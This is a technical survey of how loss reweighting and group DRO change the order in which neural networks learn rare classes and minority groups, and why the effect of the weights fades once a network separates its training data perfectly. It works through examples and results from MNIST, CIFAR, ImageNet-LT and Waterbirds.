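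Suppose one feature has a strength of 1 and belongs to a task that makes up 20% of the data, while another has a strength of 3 and belongs to a task that makes up 5%. Their utilities are 0.20 and 0.15, so the network learns the first feature before the second. Giving the rarer task's examples a weight of 2 has the same effect on the loss as doubling their frequency, so it raises the second feature's utility to 0.30 and reverses the order.

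Frequency may explain part of networks' apparent preference for simple patterns. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favor patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns happen to be common in natural data. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) found that in diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, a strong imbalance in class frequency could reverse the learning order that the classes' variance and geometry would otherwise produce.

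### Four digits with tenfold imbalance

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) tracked the order in which a network learns patterns, with and without loss weights. They used four classes from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 100 training images in each of two classes and 10 in each of the other two. They trained a small convolutional network with cross-entropy and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. In the reweighted runs, each class's weight was inversely proportional to its size, so an image of a rare digit counted ten times as much as an image of a common one.

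At successive steps they recorded a confusion matrix, a table showing how many images of each class the network assigned to each label. This reveals which distinctions the network has learned, as well as how many images it gets right. Ordinary training went through three stages:

1. By step 40, the network could tell the two common digits apart.
2. By step 150, it could tell common digits from rare ones.
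3. At step 183, it could tell the two rare digits apart.

A pass through the 220 images, in batches of 64, takes about four steps, so the first stage took about ten passes and all three stages together took more than 45. With weights, the network made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

The losses followed the same pattern. Under ordinary training, the loss on rare digits rose at first, as in the minority initial drop, and accuracy on them improved only after about 100 steps. With weights, the losses on rare and common digits fell together. The confusion matrices for test images also showed the rare digits improving much earlier, so weighting did more than help the network memorize 20 rare images sooner.

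### A two-layer model without images

To explain these stages, Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyze a much simpler model. It keeps a network's last layer, which gives each class a score, but replaces the features of example $i$ with a list of numbers $h_i$ that training can adjust directly. If $W$ is the last layer and $H$ contains the features of all examples, the scores are $WH$. This is equivalent to a two-layer linear network in which every example has its own input. The model does not use the images, on the assumption that a large network can give them whatever features reduce the loss.

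The model's target is a label matrix $Z$ with one column per example. With four classes, each column has 3/4 for the correct class and −1/4 for each of the others. Training minimizes the squared difference between $Z$ and $WH$.

A singular value decomposition splits $Z$ into independent directions, each with a singular value $\sigma$ that measures its size. Here each direction corresponds to one distinction between classes. Suppose each rare class has one example and each common class has $R$ examples.

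The direction that separates the two common classes is $(1,-1,0,0)/\sqrt2$. Every common example has a component of size $1/\sqrt2$ along it, and rare examples have none. The squares of these components sum to $2R \times \tfrac12 = R$, so the singular value is $\sqrt R$. The same calculation gives a singular value of 1 for the direction that separates the two rare classes. The direction $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$ separates common classes from rare ones. All $2R+2$ examples have a component of size $1/2$ along it, so its singular value is $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}$.

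The next step uses a solution that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). If the parameters start out small and aligned with these directions, the model learns each direction separately. Let $a$ be the share of a direction that it has learned so far. For very small training steps,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2\sigma\, a\,(1-a)$$

This produces an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow while $a$ is close to zero, because both layers are still small and each layer's growth depends on the size of the other. Then $a$ rises quickly and levels off at 1. Because the growth is exponential at first, the learning time for a very small starting point is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so a direction with twice the singular value takes about half as long to learn.

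### How weights change the learning times

Weights multiply each direction's growth rate by an effective weight $\lambda$, which is the average weight of the examples that contribute to the direction:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2\sigma\lambda\, a\,(1-a), \qquad T = \frac{1}{\sigma\lambda}$$

$T$ is the learning time, in units that depend on how small the starting point is. Zhao and Thrampoulidis weight each class in inverse proportion to the square root of its size. With their scaling, common examples have weight $\sqrt{(R+1)/R}$ and rare ones have weight $\sqrt{R+1}$. Directions that involve only common classes or only rare classes have these same effective weights. For the direction that separates common from rare classes, the effective weight is the average over $R$ common examples for every rare one, which is $(\sqrt R+1)/\sqrt{R+1}$.

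The next table gives the values for tenfold imbalance.

| Distinction | Singular value | Effective weight | Time without weights | Time with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common from common | 3.16 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| common from rare | 2.35 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| rare from rare | 1.00 | 3.32 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Without weights, the order is the same as in the MNIST experiment. The relative delay is the time between learning the first and last distinctions, divided by the time for the first:

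$$\Delta_{\text{ordinary}} = \sqrt R - 1, \qquad \Delta_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt R+1} - 1$$

Weights reduce the delay from 2.16 to about 0.13 for tenfold imbalance, and from 9 to about 0.29 for hundredfold imbalance. As $R$ increases, the delay grows indefinitely without weights but never exceeds $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41, with them.

Even the small remaining delay seems to come from an approximation in the proof. Using an average weight assumes that common and rare examples continue to contribute equally to the direction that separates them, but the features of the more heavily weighted rare examples grow faster at first. The exact initial growth rate depends on the sum of squares of each example's weight times its component. For this direction the sum is

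$$2R \times \frac14 \times \frac{R+1}{R} + 2 \times \frac14 \times (R+1) = R+1$$

The square root, $\sqrt{R+1}$, equals $\sigma\lambda$ for the other two directions. With a small enough starting point, the model therefore learns all three distinctions at nearly the same time, which strengthens the paper's conclusion.

The equation also explains why weights matter most early in training, when every direction is growing exponentially and a larger multiplier saves a lot of time. Once $a$ is close to 1, the factor $1-a$ is close to zero, so the weight has little effect. The model ends up matching $Z$ with or without weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already seen this pattern in real networks. Weighting cats or dogs up to 256 times as heavily as the other class strongly affected predictions early on, but the effect faded as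 the networks fitted their training data.

### Where the model and the experiment differ

The model predicts the order of the three stages better than their timing. In the MNIST experiment, separating common from rare digits took 3.75 times as long as separating the common digits, compared with 1.35 times in the model. Separating the rare digits took 4.6 times as long, compared with 3.2 times in the model.

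The experiment's weights also differ from the theory's, being inversely proportional to class size rather than to its square root. With the experiment's weights, the theoretical model would learn to separate the rare classes 3.2 times sooner than the common ones, reversing the order, but the real network made balanced progress.

A likely reason is that the model gives every example its own features, while a real network can use the same features for all images of a digit. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora, Zhao, Thrampoulidis and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a two-layer linear network in which the examples of a class cluster around a shared center. In this network, the time to learn a class is inversely proportional to the class's frequency rather than to the square root of that frequency. Under tenfold imbalance, the rare classes would take ten times as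 long to learn as the common ones, and weights inversely proportional to class size would make the learning times equal. The ratio of 4.6 in the experiment lies between the two models' predictions.

The experiment also used cross-entropy and Adam, whereas the theory assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent. The optimizer can matter a great deal. On a version of MNIST with thousands of rare classes, Vasudeva and colleagues found that gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, while Adam reduced the loss on both common and rare ones. They also tested Muon, an optimizer designed to make progress in all directions at similar rates. On CIFAR-10 with a class imbalance of 20 to 1, Muon reached about 20% accuracy on the rare classes after one pass, while two similar optimizers without this design reached less than 10%.

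The same paper gives evidence that weights change the order for groups defined by a shortcut, as in Waterbirds. In its colored version of MNIST, each digit had its usual color in 99% of the training images. With ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy rose quickly on images with the usual color and much more slowly on the exceptions. With a weighted loss, accuracy rose at the same rate on both. Very early in training, weighting helped the exceptions more than switching to Muon did, and combining the two helped further.

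### Swapping the digits

Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory covers only the fit to the training data, so it cannot predict accuracy on new images. It also treats class size as the only source of difficulty. Swapping which digits are common and which are rare does not change the label matrix, so the predicted learning times stay the same.

With weights, the real network classified 0 and 1 correctly from the start when they were rare and 2 and 3 were common, but it learned 2 and 3 later when the roles were swapped. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that this is because 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart. Weights sped up learning of the rare digits in every combination they tried, but weights based on class size did not make the network learn equally rare classes equally quickly.

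Group DRO starts with the same equal weights used in the MNIST experiment, but because of this difference, its updates could then give a group with a complex pattern more weight than an equally rare group with a simple one. Whether learning complex patterns earlier harms the easy groups is a separate question.

The same mechanism would also make networks learn mislabeled examples earlier, which they normally learn late. Baldock and colleagues randomized 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and found that a network at first assigned the mislabeled images to their correct classes and began to learn the wrong labels only later. A group with many such images would have a high loss while the network was still classifying them correctly, so group DRO would increase the group's weight.

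## Does fitting hard patterns early harm easy groups?

One explanation for the accuracy that easy groups lose is that worst-group training makes a network learn things in a bad order. The explanation has five premises:

1. Groups with a high loss get most of the weight early in training.
2. The network then fits those groups' patterns before the simpler patterns that most of the data share.
3. Some of what it fits early is noise or memorized detail.
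4. Features that form early persist to the end of training.
5. Easy groups therefore end up with worse features, and so with lower accuracy.

The explanation needs every step. If a network can replace its early features later, for example, a bad start does no lasting harm.

### How early the weights move

Under group DRO, small groups have extra influence from the first step, but high-loss groups gain influence gradually. An untrained network with two labels assigns each a probability of about 50%, so every group starts with a loss near 0.69 and the group weights barely change at first. These weights separate only after the losses do, at a speed that depends on the step size.

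One pass through Waterbirds takes about 37 batches of 128 images. Suppose a hard group's loss stays 0.3 above an easy group's for one pass, and both groups get an update at every step. The hard group's weight is then 1.12 times the easy group's if the step size is 0.01, and 3 times if it is 0.1. The first premise can therefore be true or false depending on the step size.

Some developers of newer methods try to limit this risk by delaying worst-group weights. *STaR-DRO* (2026) recommends starting them in the second pass or later, since some groups have high losses at first only because the network's features are immature. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) says group DRO is highly sensitive to noisy minority examples early in training, and keeps the group weights equal for the first passes. Small groups still have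 extra influence during those passes, so the method delays only the shift toward high-loss groups.

### Which patterns come first

Weights can change the order of learning but don't usually reverse it. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's experiment, performance on rare and common digits improved together once each class had equal influence.

A stronger intervention does put easy patterns last. In *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework*, Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026) divided the CIFAR-10 training images into fifths by difficulty. An image counted as hard if a partly trained network gave the correct label a low probability and put most of the remaining probability on a single wrong one. They then trained networks for 100 passes, starting with the hardest fifth and adding the next hardest every 20 passes.

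After 20 passes on only the hardest fifth of the training images, an 18-layer network (ResNet-18) was right on 37.3% of the easiest test images, compared with 88.6% after 20 passes on a random fifth. Starting with hard images made almost no difference on the hardest fifth of the test set, where accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 35.2% after starting with random images.

Group DRO never withholds the easy groups in this way. In data with a shortcut, it is also unclear which pattern the premise refers to. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label in 95% of the training images, while the bird predicts it in all of them, apart from labelling errors. Giving more weight to waterbirds on land makes the background less useful for predicting the label and leaves the bird as useful as before. The hard group therefore needs the network to learn the bird, which also predicts the label in the easy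 groups.

### Noise and memorized details

The premise about noise is the easiest to defend. Networks normally learn mislabeled examples late, and group DRO can raise the weight of a group that contains many of them. A large network can also memorize a group as small as 56 images.

But emphasizing high-loss examples from the start does not have to lower accuracy. In *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023) gave more weight to examples with higher loss at every training step and capped the weights to limit the influence of outliers. Accuracy rose by 1.0 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the average score rose by 1.9 points on GLUE, a set of language tests. The cap contributed much of the improvement on many tasks.

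The method weights individual examples, not groups, so it can reduce the influence of a single mislabeled image. By contrast, a cap on a group's weight would affect the group's correct and incorrect labels alike. The results are also averages, which could hide a loss in some easy groups. Still, they are evidence against the idea that early emphasis on hard examples is harmful in itself.

### Whether early features last

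Kommalage and colleagues also measured final accuracy, after the networks had trained on all the images. They used two networks and two schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters. The rate either declined once over the whole run or went back to its starting value whenever new images arrived. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Network | Learning rate | All images throughout | Random order | Easy first | Hard first |
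|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | one decline | 89.2 | 84.4 | 86.1 | 79.9 |
| ResNet-18 | restarts | 88.3 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 86.4 |
| VGG-16 | one decline | 89.6 | 88.1 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| VGG-16 | restarts | 89.5 | 89.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 |

The "random order" column is the fairest comparison for hard-first training, because those networks also received the images in five stages. ResNet-18 scored 4.5 points lower with hard-first order than with random order when the learning rate declined once, but only 0.9 points lower when the learning rate was restarted. With a single decline, the learning rate had fallen from 0.1 to below 0.01 by the time the easiest images arrived at pass 80, so the network could change its features only slowly. Early features persisted in this experiment largely because of the learning rate.

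The paper's text describes a "noticeable drop" on both networks when the order runs from hard to easy. Its table supports this only for ResNet-18, where accuracy was 1.1 points lower than with easy-first order. On VGG-16 the difference was 0.2 points, which is too small to mean much because the table gives no margins of error. The best of the twelve orders tried on VGG-16 began with the hardest fifth (89.1%), and the worst began with the middle fifth (86.3%). The table lists the same accuracy for that worst order on both networks, 86.29%, which may be a copying error.

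The damage to ResNet-18 was not concentrated on easy images either. With a single decline, hard-first order lowered final accuracy relative to random order by 0.8 points on the easiest fifth of the test images, about 7 points on the second-hardest fifth, and 4.6 points on the hardest fifth. Nearly all the easiest images were easy enough for the network to classify even after training in a poor order.

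*Complexity Matters* (2024) gives a different kind of evidence that early features persist. In its experiments, networks used separate parts to learn a spurious feature and a core feature, meaning one that truly determines the label. They kept the spurious feature even after fully learning the core one, so an early feature can last without preventing the network from learning a better one. The feature that lasted was the spurious one, though, rather than a hard pattern.

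### Delayed reweighting

The best-known result supporting the explanation comes from Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*. They made some classes rare in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In the "gradual" version, class sizes decline smoothly from the most common class to the rarest, which has 1% as many images. In the "step" version, half the classes keep all their images and the other half keep 1%.

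Their schedule, deferred reweighting, has two stages:

1. Train for 160 passes with ordinary, equal weights on all examples.
2. Cut the learning rate sharply and train for 40 more passes, with more weight on rare classes.

The next table compares it with weighting rare classes from the start. The figures are error rates in percent on test data with the same number of images per class.

| Dataset | Imbalance | ERM | Weights from the start | Weights from pass 160 |
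|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | gradual | 29.6 | 27.6 | 25.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | step | 36.7 | 38.1 | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | gradual | 61.7 | 66.0 | 59.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | step | 61.5 | 78.7 | 58.9 |

Delayed weights did better than early weights in every row. Early weights did worse than no weights at all in three of the four.

Cao and colleagues then tested the features directly by freezing those of networks from just before the learning rate cut and training a new linear classifier on balanced data. On the step version of CIFAR-10, features from ordinary training gave better results than those from early weighting or from sampling rare classes more often. This fits the idea that training should form the features first and correct for imbalance afterward.

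The experiment doesn't show that timing is the cause. The delayed weights began exactly when the learning rate fell, so those networks never combined large weights with large steps. They also trained with weights for 40 passes over the data instead of 200. Cao and colleagues write that the precise reason the schedule works is not fully clear.

The results above are also averages over common and rare classes, so they do not show which classes benefited. A smaller experiment on film reviews does show this. Cao and colleagues removed 90% of the negative reviews from the training data, which made positive reviews the easy class because there were more of them.

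| Method | Error on positive reviews (common) | Error on negative reviews (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.9 | 70.8 |
| weights from the start | 5.2 | 42.1 |
| delayed weights and a new loss | 4.9 | 30.8 |

The delayed method also uses a loss with a wider margin for rare classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. But nearly all of its advantage over early weights is on the rare class. The common class lost 2.3 points with early weights and 2.1 with the delayed method.

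*A Unified Perspective for Loss-Oriented Imbalanced Learning via Localization* (2023) gives the explanation more support. It compares using class-balanced weights from the start with introducing them at pass 160, and measures common and rare classes separately. Using the weights from the start held back improvement on the common classes, while introducing them later trained both common and rare classes well. The learning rate again fell at pass 160, so the same doubt applies.

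### Features and classifier trained separately

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, separated the features from the final layer that turns them into a label, both of which weights can change. They used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet whose 1,000 classes have 5 to 1,280 training images each.

They first trained whole networks with different sampling schemes. Ordinary sampling picks every image equally often, and balanced sampling picks every class equally often. A third scheme moves gradually from one to the other. At pass $t$ of $T$, the chance of picking class $j$ is

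$$p_j(t) = \Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big)\,p_j^{\text{ordinary}} + \frac{t}{T}\,p_j^{\text{balanced}}$$

With 1,000 classes, a class that has 1% of the images starts with a 1% chance of being sampled. That chance falls to 0.55% halfway through training and 0.1% at the end.

Kang and colleagues also froze the features of the network trained with ordinary sampling and changed only the classifier, in two ways. The first was to retrain it for ten passes with balanced sampling. The second needed no further training. The classifier has a list of numbers, or weight vector, for each class. Ordinary training gives common classes longer vectors, so the classifier assigns more of the doubtful images to those classes. Kang and colleagues divided each vector by its length raised to the power 0.7, so that a vector twice as long as another became only about 1.23 times as long.

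The figures are test accuracies in percent. Common classes have more than 100 training images and rare ones fewer than 20.

| Training | Common | Medium | Rare | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary sampling | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| balanced from the start | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| balanced gradually | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| ordinary features, retrained classifier | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 |
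| ordinary features, rescaled classifier | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |

Overall accuracy was higher the later balancing began, which fits the explanation. But accuracy on common classes fell by about 4 points whether balancing began at the start, came in gradually, or affected only the classifier. In the last case, the network had exactly the same features as the one that scored 65.9%, so worse features cannot explain that drop.

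A simpler cause is that the classifier now assigns more ambiguous images to rare classes. Some of those images belong to common classes, so accuracy there falls. The results are similar on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. With a 152-layer network, retraining only the classifier lowered accuracy on common classes from 78.2% to 75.9% and raised it on rare classes from 64.7% to 69.1%.

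Kang and colleagues compared features from the different sampling schemes by fitting new classifiers to each. Ordinary sampling gave the best results overall and on medium and rare classes, but not on common ones. By this measure, early balancing made features worse mainly for the classes it was meant to help.

Better features could still help common classes indirectly. A developer who has gained 12 points on rare classes could rescale the classifier less, giving up some of that gain to raise accuracy on common classes. Early balancing may therefore worsen the trade-off between rare and common classes, even though it did not lower common-class accuracy in this comparison.

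Balancing late in training can also harm common classes. When Kang and colleagues retrained the whole network in the second stage instead of just the classifier, common-class accuracy fell to 55.4%. With a tenth of the learning rate, it was 61.9%, about the same as when they retrained only the classifier. Large steps on balanced data thus damaged performance on common classes the network had already learned. This is further reason to suspect that the learning rate, and not just the timing, explains part of Cao and colleagues' result.

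### Late weights on data with a shortcut

Cao et al. and Kang et al. studied rare classes, not groups that contradict a shortcut. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already finished ordinary training, and accuracy on the majority groups of symmetric Squares still fell by more than 25 points. The networks cannot have lost that accuracy by learning hard patterns first, since they had learned the easy pattern long before group weighting began.

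Delzer and Bender also found lower confidence in the majority groups on the asymmetric version, where accuracy stayed high. A network that stops relying on a shortcut loses evidence that was correct for most images, so its confidence in an answer can fall even when the answer stays the same.

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, report results on a larger task with four classes and 16 groups. They made two versions of their dataset SpuCoSun, one with a shortcut that networks learn very quickly and one with a shortcut that they learn more slowly. They again weight average accuracy by each group's share of the training data, so it mostly reflects the majority groups.

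With the fast shortcut, ERM's average accuracy was 96.7%. Training the whole network on balanced groups lowered it to 78.1%, and keeping the ERM features but refitting the last layer lowered it to 80.1%. With the slower shortcut, the three figures were 96.0%, 79.1% and 79.9%. Refitting the last layer alone therefore lowered average accuracy by at least 16 points, and training the whole network lowered it by at most 2 more. But worst-group accuracy rose by more than 35 points in all four cases.

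### An easy-hard-easy schedule

The best order of training also depends on what makes the hard examples hard. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, calculated the best order for a simple classifier in which some inputs determine the label and the others are irrelevant. The irrelevant inputs are zero in easy examples and vary widely in hard ones. Half the examples are easy.

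The classifier has to match the rule on the relevant inputs and give the irrelevant ones as little weight as possible. Training on hard examples first was better for matching the rule, while training on easy examples first was better for ignoring the irrelevant inputs. With a constant learning rate and little regularization, the best schedule went from easy examples to hard ones and back to easy ones.

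Two changes to the setting altered this result. Strong regularization penalized parameter size enough to suppress the irrelevant inputs, and training on hard examples first became the best order. When Mignacco and Mori also optimized the learning rate at each moment, training on easy examples first was best in every case they examined. The best learning rate dropped sharply when training moved to the hard examples.

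They then tested the easy-hard-easy schedule on Cluttered CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, and it outperformed both one-way orders, which suggests that the result is not limited to the simple model. But neither experiment has groups, shortcuts or wrong labels, and the theory uses a fresh example at every step, so the model cannot memorize. Sagawa and colleagues needed strong regularization for group DRO on the image datasets, so the most relevant result may be that starting with hard examples works best in the simple model when regularization is strong.

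Zhou and Wu (2021), in *Which Samples Should be Learned First*, explain the disagreement between such results with a formula. If $p_{\text{train}}(d)$ is the share of training examples with difficulty $d$, and $p_{\text{ideal}}(d)$ is the share that would be best for learning the task, the best weight is

$$w(d) = \frac{p_{\text{ideal}}(d)}{p_{\text{train}}(d)}$$

If 80% of the training data is easy and an even split would be ideal, easy examples should have a weight of 0.625 and hard ones a weight of 2.5. If the hard examples are mostly mislabeled, their ideal share is much smaller and the easy ones should have more weight. The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows the ideal shares in advance, but it shows why one rule about training order cannot suit both a group that is hard because it is small and a group that is hard because its labels are wrong.

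### When the easy pattern is a shortcut

The explanation depends on simple, common patterns being a good foundation for later learning. Shortcuts are often simple and common too, so a network that learns easy patterns first may learn to rely on shortcuts. Joshi and colleagues describe the shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA as simple features that networks learn very early.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) argues that a spurious feature harms a network only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. Its experiments used prediction depth, Baldock and colleagues' measure of how many layers a network needs before its prediction stops changing. Spurious features harder than the core feature did no harm. Easy ones appeared in the early layers soon after training began, even when the problem was not visible in overall accuracy.

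Two theoretical results describe how strong the early preference can be. In the two-layer network of *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), each feature has a noise-to-signal ratio, $R_s$ for the spurious feature and $R_c$ for the core one. At a point early in training, the core feature's contribution to the output is at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$, plus terms that are small in large problems. If $R_s$ is a tenth of $R_c$, this bound is about 0.14, and the network relies almost entirely on the spurious feature, even if the core feature is the better predictor. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves a similar result for gradient descent, which learns the spurious feature very quickly and hardly learns the core one at first.

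A condition in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows how group weights could prevent this. In its simplified model, the network learns the spurious feature first if

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the two features and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If $\alpha$ is 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the shortcut wins whenever it is more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. Equal group weights reduce the effective share to 0.5. The left side is then zero, and the shortcut has no head start however strong it is.

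Delaying the weights restores the shortcut's head start. The network makes its first passes over data in which the shortcut works 95% of the time, and *Complexity Matters* found that stronger or simpler spurious features slow the learning of the core feature. The two main remedies therefore conflict, since early weights protect the features from the shortcut but expose them to the noise and instability that delayed weights avoid.

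The conflict is less serious if the network eventually learns both features, as it did in *Complexity Matters*, because a new last layer can then use the other feature instead of the shortcut. Groups that are easy because the shortcut works for them do better when the network keeps using it. An easy-first order could therefore preserve their accuracy by keeping the network reliant on the shortcut, which also keeps accuracy low on the hard groups.

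### What a direct test would look like

A brief literature search found no experiment that varied only when group weighting began and measured accuracy on easy groups. In a similar experiment, Kang and colleagues compared balanced and gradually balanced sampling, with the same number of passes and the same learning-rate schedule. Accuracy on common classes was almost the same (61.8% and 61.9%). But they balanced classes instead of groups, used fixed sampling rules instead of group DRO, and did less balancing overall in the gradual version.

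Balanced sampling may also reduce accuracy on some easy groups because the network never sees many of their images. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) notes that balanced sampling with early stopping shows the network only part of the majority groups, and reports a share of 44% for a CelebA model that stopped after three passes. With four equally sampled groups, however, one pass would show the network roughly 44% of the majority groups' images, and three passes would show it about 83%, which still leaves many unseen.

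A direct test could use Waterbirds or CelebA and follow these steps:

1. Train several copies of a network from the same starting parameters, with a constant learning rate for the first two thirds of training.
2. Give half the copies extra weight on hard groups in the first third only, and the other half the same extra weight in the second third only. Use ordinary weights for the remainder of these two thirds.
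3. Train all copies in the same way for the final third, with equal group weights and the same declining learning rate.
4. Report test accuracy for every group, then refit the last layer on data in the original proportions and measure again.
5. Repeat the experiment after flipping some of the labels in the hard groups.

Weights should multiply the losses instead of changing the sampling, so that every copy trains on each image equally often. They should also follow a schedule set in advance, because group DRO's own weights depend on the losses and would therefore differ between the copies.

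If fitting hard patterns early harms easy groups, the copies with early weights should have lower accuracy on those groups, even though the final third of training is identical for both sets of copies. Refitting the last layer should not close the gap, and flipped labels should widen it. If the drop in accuracy comes mainly from the classifier, both sets should score about the same, and refitting the last layer should restore most of the easy groups' accuracy in both.

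## Why reweighting fades when a network fits its data perfectly

Weights can change what a network learns first without changing what it has learned after long training. A weight sets how much an error on one example counts relative to errors on others, and a network that fits its data perfectly makes no training errors. Extra weight can still make the network more confident about some examples, but long training eventually makes it confident about all of them.

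### Weights as a ratio of probabilities

Importance weighting lets a developer train on data from one population for use in another. If $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are an example's probabilities in the two populations, its weight is $p_{\text{test}}/p_{\text{train}}$. The expected weighted loss in the training population then equals the expected loss in the test population:

$$\sum_{x,y} p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\,\ell(\theta;x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p_{\text{test}}(x,y)\,\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

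Suppose portable machines produced 10% of the X-rays in a training set but produce 40% of those at the hospital that will use the model. Portable X-rays then get a weight of 4 and the others 0.67. Reweighting works only if every kind of test example also occurs in training, because weights can't make up for missing data.

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe two common cases of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label for a given input does not, so the weight depends only on the input. In target shift, the label proportions change but the examples with each label look the same, so the weight depends only on the label. The weights can make training unstable when the sample is small. One remedy is to raise them to a power between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, which turns a weight of 100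 into 10. This makes training more stable, but the weighted data no longer match the test population exactly.

Weights have a lasting effect on a model that must make some errors. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between blurred photographs of three landbirds and one waterbird. It must give all four the same probability of being a waterbird, and the average loss is lowest when this probability is 1/4. If the waterbird has a weight of 9, the best probability is $9/(9+3) = 3/4$, and the model's prediction changes from "landbird" to "waterbird". More training does not undo this, because no choice of parameters fits all four photographs.

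Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on two crescent-shaped classes that no straight line can separate. After 10,000 passes through the data, the linear classifier's boundary still depended on the class weights, and it misclassified more of whichever class had less weight. The neural network separated the classes completely, and its final predictions did not depend on the class weights.

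### The maximum-margin argument

A linear classifier gives each input a score, $\theta \cdot x$, and predicts the label $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Multiplying the score by the correct label $y$ gives the example's margin, $m = y\,(\theta\cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. With two labels, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. The data are separable if some choice of $\theta$ gives every training example a positive margin. The argument that weights then stop mattering has four steps:

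1. Gradient descent keeps enlarging the parameters. Once every margin is positive, doubling $\theta$ doubles all the margins and lowers all the losses. A margin of 2 has a loss of 0.127, while a margin of 4 has a loss of 0.018. The total loss approaches zero but never reaches it.
2. The points nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient. If two points have margins of 5 and 10, the first has about 150 times the loss of the second. When the parameters double, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000.
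3. The boundary therefore moves toward the position that is farthest from its nearest points. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of $\theta$ approaches the maximum-margin classifier for any separable dataset and any starting point, provided the steps are small enough.
4. Weights do not change that position. A point with a weight of 3 contributes the same loss as three copies of the point, and extra copies do not change its distance from the boundary.

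The conclusion also holds for weights that are not whole numbers. When a margin is large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight of $k$ turns this into

$$k\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln k)}$$

Giving a point a weight of $k$ therefore has the same effect as lowering its margin by $\ln k$, which is 2.3 for a weight of 10 and 5.5 for a weight of 256. The margins grow without limit, so this fixed reduction eventually becomes negligible. A weight of zero is an exception because it removes the point.

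For example, suppose a line has negative points at −3 and −1 and positive points at 1 and 4. The maximum-margin boundary is at 0, halfway between −1 and 1. It depends only on the locations of these two nearest points, so adding ten copies of the point at 1 or the point at 4 does not move it. Moving the point at 1 to 2 shifts the boundary to 0.5.

Deleting the point at 1 also moves the boundary, which now approaches 1 rather than 1.5, the midpoint of the new gap. This is because a classifier on a line needs an intercept, a constant added to the score, and Soudry and colleagues note that gradient descent treats the intercept as one more parameter to keep small. This limit doesn't depend on the example weights either.

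The maximum-margin classifier can do poorly on a small class. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, note that data with many features are often separable. They simulated 10,000 examples with 4,000 features, with 15% of the examples in the smaller class. To separate the data, the classifier pushed more than half of the smaller class's training examples to the edge of the margin. It does not shift new examples this way, so many more of them fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and the smaller class loses more accuracy than the larger one.

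### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

Byrd and Lipton tested whether weights also lose their effect in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 passes over 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10, using weight ratios of up to 256:1 in favor of either class and nine random starts for each ratio. They tracked the share of test images that each network labeled "dog", because weights could shift this share without changing overall accuracy.

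The strong early effect of the weights had faded by the end of training. The share then had no clear relationship to the weights, and all the unregularized networks trained on the full data had accuracies between 80% and 85%. The share also had no clear relationship to the weights for images of other objects, such as trucks and frogs, which the networks still had to label as cats or dogs.

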